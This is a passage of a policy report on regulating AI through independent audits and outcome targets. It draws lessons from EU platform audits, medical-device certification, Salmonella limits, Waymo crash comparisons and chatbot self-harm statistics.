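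Finally, the auditor reports a conclusion and a level of confidence in it. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, from "limited assurance", in which the auditor says only that nothing wrong came to light. Both kinds of assurance apply only to the version and period examined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Publishing the method along with the conclusion lets others judge how much the audit covered.

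### The EU's audits of large platforms

The best evidence on how such audits work for online services comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

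The platforms passed most of what the auditors judged. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services in the second year of audits.

| Auditors' conclusions on individual obligations | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

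These percentages leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor passes a platform on 76 obligations, fails it on 4 and declines to judge 20, the platform's pass rate is 95%.

The overall verdicts look much worse. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, mostly because EU rules require one if a service fails a single obligation. Google (2025) objected that EY had to give each of its services a negative opinion despite finding it compliant with 94% of the audited obligations. Google has a point, since a badly kept document can lead to the same verdict as a dangerous product. But the 94% figure has a similar fault, because publishing a contact address counts as much as assessing risks to children.

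Auditors also declined to judge whether platforms had met some of their most important obligations. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first year, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the core duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. The European Commission was already investigating the platforms on these points, and the auditors said that it might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding a conclusion on these grounds. Albert suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. That fear would be understandable, but withholding conclusions leaves the public without an independent opinion on the duties where one is most needed.

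EY's report on YouTube also gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. The algorithms that choose what people see are among the main things a risk assessment should cover. *Beyond the Checkbox*, which examined four first-year reports, found that their auditors dealt with algorithms using inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

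Where the law is vague, the auditors often let the platforms define its terms. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give legal interpretations. It copied the text of the Act into its criteria and added Meta's definitions where there were any. Facebook counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY did not say whether it satisfied the Act. All eight platforms compared in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* passed on the duty to let influencers label their advertising, though their auditors disagreed about what the duty required.

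Auditors did better with precise duties. In 43% of the 2025 reports, they found that the platform had failed in its duty to tell people promptly what it had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors can check this by reading the notices. The audits also made some of the platforms' internal definitions public for the first time, so regulators can dispute them.

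The most critical auditor in the first year was the consulting firm FTI, which audited X, formerly Twitter. FTI judged X's risk assessments despite the Commission's investigation and found them inadequate. X cited the investigation in declining to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, then replaced FTI with BDO for the following period (X, 2025). BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement during such investigations, and BDO did so.

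In KPMG's count, which included its own audits, X then had no negative conclusions on individual obligations. X may have improved, and changing auditors can be healthy, but X was able to replace a strict auditor with one whose approach to the disputed duties it could predict. Some of the apparent progress between the two years may therefore come from changes in the auditing.

The audits for 2025–26 have a wider scope. They can draw on the Commission's new guidelines on protecting minors, under which platforms should no longer rely on users' self-declared ages. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors could use them as benchmarks, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. That would give auditors an alternative to the platforms' definitions.

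### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, avoids the problem of vague criteria. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no pass mark, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with poor results.

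For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The 373 employers with no posted audit report may still have complied with the law. Some presumably used no automated hiring tool. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If a manager makes the final choice, the employer may conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from those that broke the law.

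Nearly all the published audits reported passing ratios, according to Galdón-Clavell. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law and had received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few can complain. The department examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

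A drafter could prevent much of this by requiring employers that use screening software but consider themselves exempt to file a short explanation, which would give the city a list of employers to check.

### Breast implants that passed every inspection

Auditors of medical devices have a much longer history, and in their best-known failure a manufacturer deceived them. About 300,000 women around the world received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a certifier, called a *notified body*, to examine the implants' design and the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

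TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial one. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had told staff to hide this from the certifier. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants, and a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

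TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to review the quality system and that PIP had deceived it too. But a quality system can look excellent on paper even if the factory doesn't follow it. Comparing PIP's invoices for approved silicone with the number of implants it sold would probably have revealed the deception.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to stay alert and take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in another case.

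The ruling was a reasonable reading of the law at the time, but the law was weak. A certifier that sees only the documents a manufacturer prepared is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look further.

The EU had already begun to change the rules. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made these visits compulsory, though only at least once every five years, and requires notified bodies to test a sample of devices from production. It also generally bars a lead auditor from inspecting the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

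Surprise inspections should be cheaper for AI than for implants. An auditor can open ordinary accounts and test a chatbot on any day, without travelling to a factory. The auditor can also check that customers are using the model the company submitted for assessment, the equivalent of testing an implant's silicone. That check requires access to the company's computers, which the law has to grant in advance.

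### Who pays the auditor

PIP paid its auditor, TÜV Rheinland, and platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client, as FTI did, so auditors have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers tried to make audits more accurate by assigning the auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but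 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI company's safety practices. Even so, the experiment is unusually strong evidence that auditors' terms of work affect what they report.

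A regulator could assign AI auditors at random from an approved list and bill the company. But few organisations can audit the most advanced models, so the list would be short at first. Until more auditors exist, the law could at least require a company that dismisses its auditor to explain why in public.

Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

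Whoever funds an audit can also influence it by narrowing its scope. Galdón-Clavell discloses that the funding terms limited the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so it did not assess other issues such as privacy.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

Readers of an audit report need to know how far the auditor had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

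| Level | What the auditor examines | Access and trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, matching the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as a whole | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet |
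| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company allocates computing power, and what its managers decided. To protect secrets, a company could let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, and only on its premises.

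The scale would make it harder to pass off a modest audit as a thorough one. An AAL-1 report on a model could be accurate and still miss a risk that the company had concealed. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP had the same weakness. Ruling out such deception is much harder, though some simple checks, such as examining PIP's invoices, don't require the highest level of access. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more demand for audits, which makes their admission that the top two levels are out of reach more convincing.

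### California's new audit laws

California's SB 1119 is the only American law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot, if that is later. It must then have another every two years, and before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This will include most companion chatbot start-ups, although a small company's chatbot can be as dangerous as a large one's.

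The auditor reports whether the operator adopted and followed policies for meeting the law's requirements. The report must also describe the operator's precautions and how the operator tested them. The law doesn't require the auditor to run separate tests or to give an opinion on whether the chatbot is safe. It gives the auditor access to "all documentation reasonably necessary", which may or may not include real conversations, and doesn't mention access to the model. To protect secrets and privacy, the operator may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the operator's premises.

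Few people will see the full report.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Operator | The full report |
| Attorney general | A summary within 30 business days; the report itself only on request and "for cause", with reasonable redactions |
| Public | A high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days |

The operator supplies both summaries. An officer of the company must attest that the attorney general's version is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs a reason to ask for the full report, but may not be able to see the best reasons without it. Complaints could also provide reasons, since the attorney general must set up a channel for them by 2028.

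GovBuddy's text of SB 1119 has two versions of the audit section, and the second applies if a companion bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The second version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence and a requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules for every audit of an AI company's internal controls that is needed to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists these rules. Auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign staff who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the matter under audit as employees of the client. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the enacted text doesn't.

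The detailed rules apply to auditors on a state registry, which needn't open until January 1, 2029. Registration becomes compulsory that day, when many first audits are also due. Unless the registry opens early, an operator that has its audit done in 2028 can use an unregistered auditor, who must be "independent" but isn't subject to the detailed rules. Registration also doesn't test competence, since the state publishes the auditor's credentials but expressly does not endorse them.

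One especially useful clause of AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. But the auditor sends the report to the client, and SB 1119 doesn't list those limits among the things the attorney general's summary must cover. An operator could therefore refuse an auditor important records without the attorney general learning of it from the summary.

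Newsom signed a third bill, SB 813, on the same day as AB 1405. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Their audits would come closer to assessing whether a system is safe, but no company has to hire these organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that they can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

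The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both audit bills because it feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. The alliance did welcome August amendments that removed a proposed state standards commission and clarified that audits under SB 813 are voluntary. Companies that expect a good result will probably volunteer first, so readers may learn little about the rest of the industry from the early reports.

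California could improve its compulsory audits at little cost. The auditor could send the attorney general the full report directly, including the section on what the operator withheld. The law could also require the auditor to test the chatbot unannounced, using ordinary children's accounts. These changes would make it harder for an operator to pass with good paperwork alone, though neither would prove that a chatbot is safe.

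## Setting a target for observed harm

An outcome target directly limits the number of people an AI system hurts, which audits and test scores don't show. But the target means little until the drafter has decided how to count the people harmed.

### The choices in a harm rate

The illustrative target for chatbots was at most one case of encouraged self-harm a year per million users under 18. Every part of that target involved a choice, and a different choice could put an operator in breach even if its chatbot stayed the same.

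The drafter first chooses which harm to target. Deaths matter most and are the hardest to dispute, but they are rare, so a small operator could run a dangerous chatbot for years without causing one. Exposures, such as messages that encourage self-harm, are more frequent but less closely tied to injury. A total that combines minor and serious harms mostly tracks the minor ones, because there are more of them.

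The next choice is which measure of use to divide the harm by. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 dangerous replies a month to a million users, who hold 50 million conversations. That is one dangerous reply per 10,000 users, or two per million conversations. If the operator then gets its users to chat twice as often and the dangerous replies rise to 150, the rate per conversation falls by a quarter while the rate per user rises by half. Miles are a sensible measure for cars because people need to travel. More conversation isn't a benefit in itself, so a chatbot target should usually be set per user.

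A fixed limit is the simplest baseline. A limit based on a firm's past rate of harm is easier to negotiate, but it favours firms that started with a high rate. Comparing users with people who don't use the product comes closest to showing whether the product does harm, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier than those who don't, in which case more of them might harm themselves even if the chatbot helped.

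A monthly limit can reveal a bad update quickly, though a month may contain too few events to tell a dangerous product from an unlucky one. A yearly limit is less affected by chance, but the developer may have replaced the model several times by the end of the year.

The operator has a reason to undercount injuries, so an outside body that can see both medical records and conversations with the AI system needs to count them.

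Finally, the drafter has to decide how far a firm should be held responsible for results it only partly controls. American meat inspectors lost a court case over this question.

### *Salmonella* and the meat grinder

The American limits on *Salmonella* worked much like an outcome target that counts exposures. Inspectors tested finished meat, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) based the limit for each product on the national average. For ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could test positive. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row would lose its federal inspectors, and without inspection it couldn't sell its meat.

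Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas grinder, failed the first series in late 1998 with 47% of its samples positive. It failed the second with 20.8%, although the company said its own tests of parallel samples found only 7.5%. When the third series also went badly, the department prepared to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. The Department of Agriculture didn't dispute this, but replied that a company that grinds meat should match its precautions to the meat it buys. The appeals court sided with the company in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), in an opinion by Higginbotham. The law let the department act against a plant whose insanitary conditions had "rendered" meat harmful, which the court took to mean that the harm must arise in the plant. The inspectors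 tested only the meat leaving the plant, so they couldn't show how much contamination the plant had added.

A hypothetical plant that buys meat with 20% of samples positive and sells it at the same rate misses the target, although it added no contamination. Another plant that buys meat at 1% and sells it at 7% meets the target, even though the rate rose while the meat was in its hands.

The ruling interpreted one statute and doesn't show that the limit was bad policy. A limit on the finished product gives a grinder a reason to choose its suppliers carefully and demand cleaner meat. The court also distinguished an earlier case that upheld a rule requiring fish smokers to heat their fish enough to prevent botulism, even though the spores came in with the fish. A regulator could therefore require a plant to treat contamination that came from outside, but under this law it couldn't limit contamination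 in the finished product.

### What became of the limits

The department kept testing. If a plant failed two series of tests, inspectors would review its whole safety system, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. The department was now using the limit to choose which plants to inspect closely. Its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) still uses poultry limits this way and also publishes each plant's category online.

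Between 2017 and 2021, the number of chicken samples with *Salmonella* fell by more than half, but the estimated rate of human infections stayed flat, according to FSIS (2022). The infection figure covers all sources, including other foods, so it could mask a drop in infections from chicken. The limits also counted a trace of a mild strain the same as a heavy dose of a dangerous one, so plants could have removed the less dangerous contamination first.

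FSIS tried to fix this second fault. Its *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) proposed to ban the sale of ground turkey and most raw chicken products if they contained at least ten *Salmonella* bacteria per gram and any trace of the strains most dangerous to people. FSIS had also considered a limit for live flocks arriving at the plant, but dropped the idea because the research didn't support a threshold and small producers feared the cost. It withdrew the whole proposal in April 2025 after receiving 7,089 comments. The withdrawal notice, *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025), records that FSIS's legal authority was again among the most disputed points.

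The Salmonella limit for ground beef hasn't changed since 1996, according to *Food Safety* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. It adds that animals can pick up the bacteria on farms, where a different agency has jurisdiction. The USDA has also delayed enforcing a newer limit for breaded stuffed chicken because it now considers the tests inaccurate, and Consumer Reports has asked it to release the evidence (Beach (2026), in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*).

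Two other approaches deal better with the question of control. A pilot that began in 2026 lets plants measure *Salmonella* at each stage of processing (The Poultry Site, *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants*, 2026). These measurements could supply the comparison the court found missing, though participation is voluntary and plants that take part can ask to do less of their routine sampling. The European Union has set targets for live flocks since 2003, which puts the duty where much of the contamination starts. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), a campaign group that favours stricter American rules, reports that this policy has been credited with a significant fall in human cases.

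### AI harms with several causes

Like the grinder, a chatbot operator can inherit faults from its supplier, the developer. A child may also be in despair because of bullying or illness, which neither company caused.

A legislature can avoid a repeat of Supreme Beef's first lesson by stating in the statute that a firm is responsible for harm it could have reduced, even if the harm began elsewhere. It can then set the target on what the firm controls most. An operator has little control over how many of its users harm themselves, but its own chatbot writes every message it sends them. A limit on messages that encourage self-harm would raise far fewer arguments about cause than a limit on injuries. The target should apply to the developer when the fault is one that every operator inherits.

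A regulator can measure how many injuries a product adds. Technology firms often release a new feature to a random share of users first. If a firm did this with a feature that remembers past conversations, and researchers followed both groups, a difference in self-harm would probably be due to the feature, because chance alone decided who got it. This comparison separates the product's effect from the users' other troubles, which a simple count of injuries can't do. It would be wrong to test a safeguard already known to help this way, since some users would have to go without it, and serious injuries may be too rare for a difference to show up.

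### The careful and competent driver

Driverless cars are the strongest case for an outcome target. Crashes are easy to recognise, cars record the miles they drive, and human drivers provide a comparison.

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to set principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without driverless cars.

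The government published draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or distracted. It also reports that an earlier request for evidence produced no clear definition. The draft therefore relies on behaviours that officials can test before they authorise a car, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

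This makes the British rule less of an outcome target than it sounds. At authorisation it works as a system requirement, since officials examine what the car can do. The department reasons that if cars show the right behaviours, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is plausible but unproven. The Act requires a yearly review of the fleet's performance, which could test it.

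That review will be difficult because police records don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so nobody can simply look up how often the careful ones crash. The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure, but it is a lower standard than the one Parliament chose.

### How Waymo compares itself with people

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the best-known comparison with average drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

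The calculation depends on several of the choices above.

- **Harm.** Waymo counts any crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too.
- **Reporting.** Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety agency, whereas people don't tell the police about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to allow for this.
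- **Place.** Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
- **Roads.** The human rate covers ordinary streets and excludes freeways.

The reporting adjustment makes less difference than a sceptic might expect. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. Location matters more, since human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco roads that Waymo uses, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below that of local drivers, but only 66% below that of drivers in Phoenix. A law that set one national figure would therefore be stricter in some cities than in others.

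The average also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, other drivers presumably caused some of these.

Waymo has a stake in the result, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. But it builds its crash count on public federal reports and lists which ones it used, so outsiders can repeat the work. Insurance claims offer another check. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, though that study also relies partly on Waymo's data. AI companies publish nothing comparable about chatbots.

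### California acts despite the average

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, which evidently didn't prevent the later ones.

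Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred on Route 101, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets. This was the second such pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

An injury target would not have triggered this order, because these incidents added nothing to the injury count. Waymo's good average on city streets is also weak evidence of its safety in freeway construction zones, since the human benchmark excludes freeways. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but driverless cars running the same software may all make the same mistake, as the three on Route 101 apparently did. The DMV could reasonably act before one of the cars hit a worker.

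The argument against the order is that more people could be hurt while it lasts, because some passengers will now take freeway trips with human drivers, and Waymo's cars may be safer on freeways overall. A published comparison for freeways would help to settle this. Without one, the DMV had to weigh repeated failures after an attempted correction against a possible benefit of unknown size. Its condition for lifting the order fits the problem, because Waymo has to show that it has fixed the behaviour, whatever its crash rate.

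An AI law with an outcome target should give the regulator a similar power. A chatbot may be well under the limit for harmful messages and still have a fault that appears whenever a child mentions a particular method of suicide. The regulator shouldn't have to wait until the chatbot reaches the limit before acting.

### Two pictures of Instagram

Online platforms have measured exposure to harmful content for years. To estimate the prevalence of such content, a company draws a random sample of content views and has reviewers decide whether each item broke its rules. If 2 out of 10,000 sampled views were of hate speech, the estimated prevalence of hate speech is 0.02%. Because the method counts views, a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one, and a post deleted before anyone saw it doesn't count at all.

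Meta publishes such figures for Facebook and Instagram. In the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that hate speech made up about 0.02% of views on Instagram, and bullying and harassment 0.05 to 0.06%. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the following quarter and found that the company had stated them fairly.

An internal Instagram survey from the same year showed far worse results. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described it to the US Senate in November 2023. Among users under 16, 26% recalled a bad experience in the previous week from seeing hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances that week.

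Both sets of figures can be correct, and much of the gap arises because one measures the share of views and the other measures the share of teenagers. Suppose a teenager sees 1,500 posts, stories and comments a week, of which 0.02% are hate speech. The chance of seeing at least one such item is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1,500, or about 26%. The close match with the survey is a coincidence, since the 1,500 is assumed, and in reality some teenagers see a lot of hate speech while others see none. But the calculation shows how hate speech can make up a tiny share of views and still reach a large share of children.

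The two methods also count different things.

| | Prevalence | User survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Content that breaks the platform's rules | What the user experienced as bad |
| Divided by | All views | Users asked |
| Who judges | The platform's reviewers | The user |
| Main blind spot | Harm within the rules, and much of what happens in private messages | Things the user forgot or didn't recognise as harmful |

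Unwanted advances are the clearest example. A stranger might write "you're pretty, how old are you?" to a 13-year-old girl. The message is private and may not break any rule, so it is unlikely to appear in the prevalence figure, but the girl can report it in a survey.

Surveys have faults too. People misremember when something happened, those who answer may have had worse experiences than those who don't, and a small change in wording can change the result. A platform also can't control what every user finds hostile, so it would be unfair to fine it automatically when a survey figure rises by a percentage point. Prevalence has the opposite weakness, as EY's check shows. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated the figure properly without learning whether it captures what hurts children.

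Prevalence is therefore the better measure for a legal limit, as long as the law defines the content and outsiders draw the sample. A survey is better for checking whether the limit covers the right harm. The regulator should run the survey, as Ofcom already does with British internet users, because a company could word its own questions to get fewer reports of harm. If prevalence falls for two years but children report as many bad experiences as before, the definition probably needs to change.

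### A target built on OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures for chatbots are OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. As with Instagram, the share of messages is smaller than the share of people, even though the definition used for messages is wider.

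Requiring OpenAI to reduce the 0.15% would be a mistake, because the figure describes the people who come to ChatGPT. OpenAI could lower it most quickly by turning those people away, and a chatbot that helped them well might raise it by attracting more of them.

The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes its users more suicidal. In a federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only a week. The yearly share of users could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to nearly 8%, if different people did each week. The rate among users could therefore be higher or lower than the national one, depending on how often the same people show these signs. The comparison is also limited because ChatGPT has users all over the world and an explicit sign in a chat isn't the same as a plan reported in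 a survey.

A workable target would concern ChatGPT's replies. It could limit the share of conversations with signs of suicidal planning in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or gave instructions. This would require several things that OpenAI's published estimates don't supply:

1. A legal definition of a sign of planning and of an encouraging reply, with examples for difficult cases.
2. A fixed method of detection. OpenAI warned that with such rare conversations, small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. A company that improved its detector could appear to have a more dangerous product.
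3. An outside check of conversations that the detector did not flag, because a missed cry for help would otherwise disappear from the count.
4. Privacy safeguards for the people whose worst moments the checkers would read.
5. Separate figures for children, which depend on how well the company identifies them.

The legislature would also have to choose the limit. If the roughly 1.5 million users behind the 0.15% each had one such conversation a week, a limit of 1 bad reply in 10,000 would permit 150 a week, or 7,800 a year. Few politicians would want to defend that figure to a bereaved family. But a limit of zero would be an output ban that no operator could be sure of meeting. The legislature could instead use the limit as a trigger. An operator that exceeded it would have to investigate and correct the fault, but staying below it would not protect an operator from liability for a reply it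 could reasonably have prevented. The USDA eventually used its *Salmonella* limits in much the same way.

### Lawsuits as targets without a number

The suits eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 work like an outcome rule with no limit set in advance. A court decides afterwards whether the company's conduct was unlawful.

How much harm is too much depends on the legal claim. Under the federal test for unfair business practices, which many states follow in some form, the injury must be substantial, consumers must not have been able to reasonably avoid it, and the benefits must not outweigh it. Applying this test is like choosing a tolerable rate of harm, except that a judge or jury does it case by case. A deception claim doesn't require a rate. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for children while knowing otherwise, the states can win by proving that the company made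 the statement and knew it was false.

Lawsuits have advantages over a numerical target. They can address a harm that no legislator foresaw, such as a chatbot feeding a user's delusions. The parties can also demand each other's documents, so the states may see internal test results and conversation logs that an ordinary auditor would not.

Terrible cases alone can't establish a harm rate. ChatGPT has a billion users a week, so some people will harm themselves after talking to it even if it prevents more suicides than it causes. The states chose their cases because they ended badly, and people don't file complaints when a chatbot persuades a teenager to call a crisis line, so a verdict would reveal little about whether ChatGPT is safer than its rivals. Preventing suicides still wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it ignored a fault it could have fixed, just as a drug company that saves many lives still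 has to warn of a known side effect. Proving cause is also hard when a user was already ill, although new EU product liability rules ease that burden for some claims.

Such suits often end in a settlement that lists things the company must do, which turns a complaint about outcomes into system requirements. The American tobacco litigation nearly produced a target for outcomes instead. In June 1997 state attorneys general and cigarette companies agreed on a plan that required smoking by minors to fall by 30% in five years, 50% in seven and 60% in ten. The industry would pay $80 million for each percentage point of any shortfall, up to $2 billion a year. The plan needed a federal law, which Congress never passed. The settlement that most states signed in 1998 relied on payments and marketing restrictions, including a ban on cartoon characters in advertisements.

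The abandoned plan dealt with shared causes by charging the industry as a whole, so no one had to trace each new smoker to a single company's advertising. That would have been impossible, since prices, parents and fashion also affect whether teenagers smoke. But a company that worked hard to put teenagers off smoking would have shared the benefit with competitors that did nothing. A similar charge on chatbot companies would need at least a reliable national count of the harm. Surveys of teenage smoking already existed in 1997, but there is no equivalent yet for self-harm that a chatbot encouraged.

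## Calculating how much evidence a rule needs

A count of harmful events can be accurate and still too small to show whether a firm has met its target. Tests for forbidden output have the same problem. The drafters of a rule can calculate in advance how much evidence is needed to check a limit, and for some limits nobody could collect that much in time.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from a chatbot's logs and finds nothing harmful. The chatbot may be harmless, or the auditor may have been lucky. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations and n the number the auditor reads. Each conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are harmless is

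> (1 − p)^n

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, which is very close to

> p = 3 / n

After 1,000 clean conversations, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million. If one conversation is harmful, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 conversations instead of 3,000.

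The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and that the system stays the same. Three thousand variations on ten questions provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the developer changes the model.

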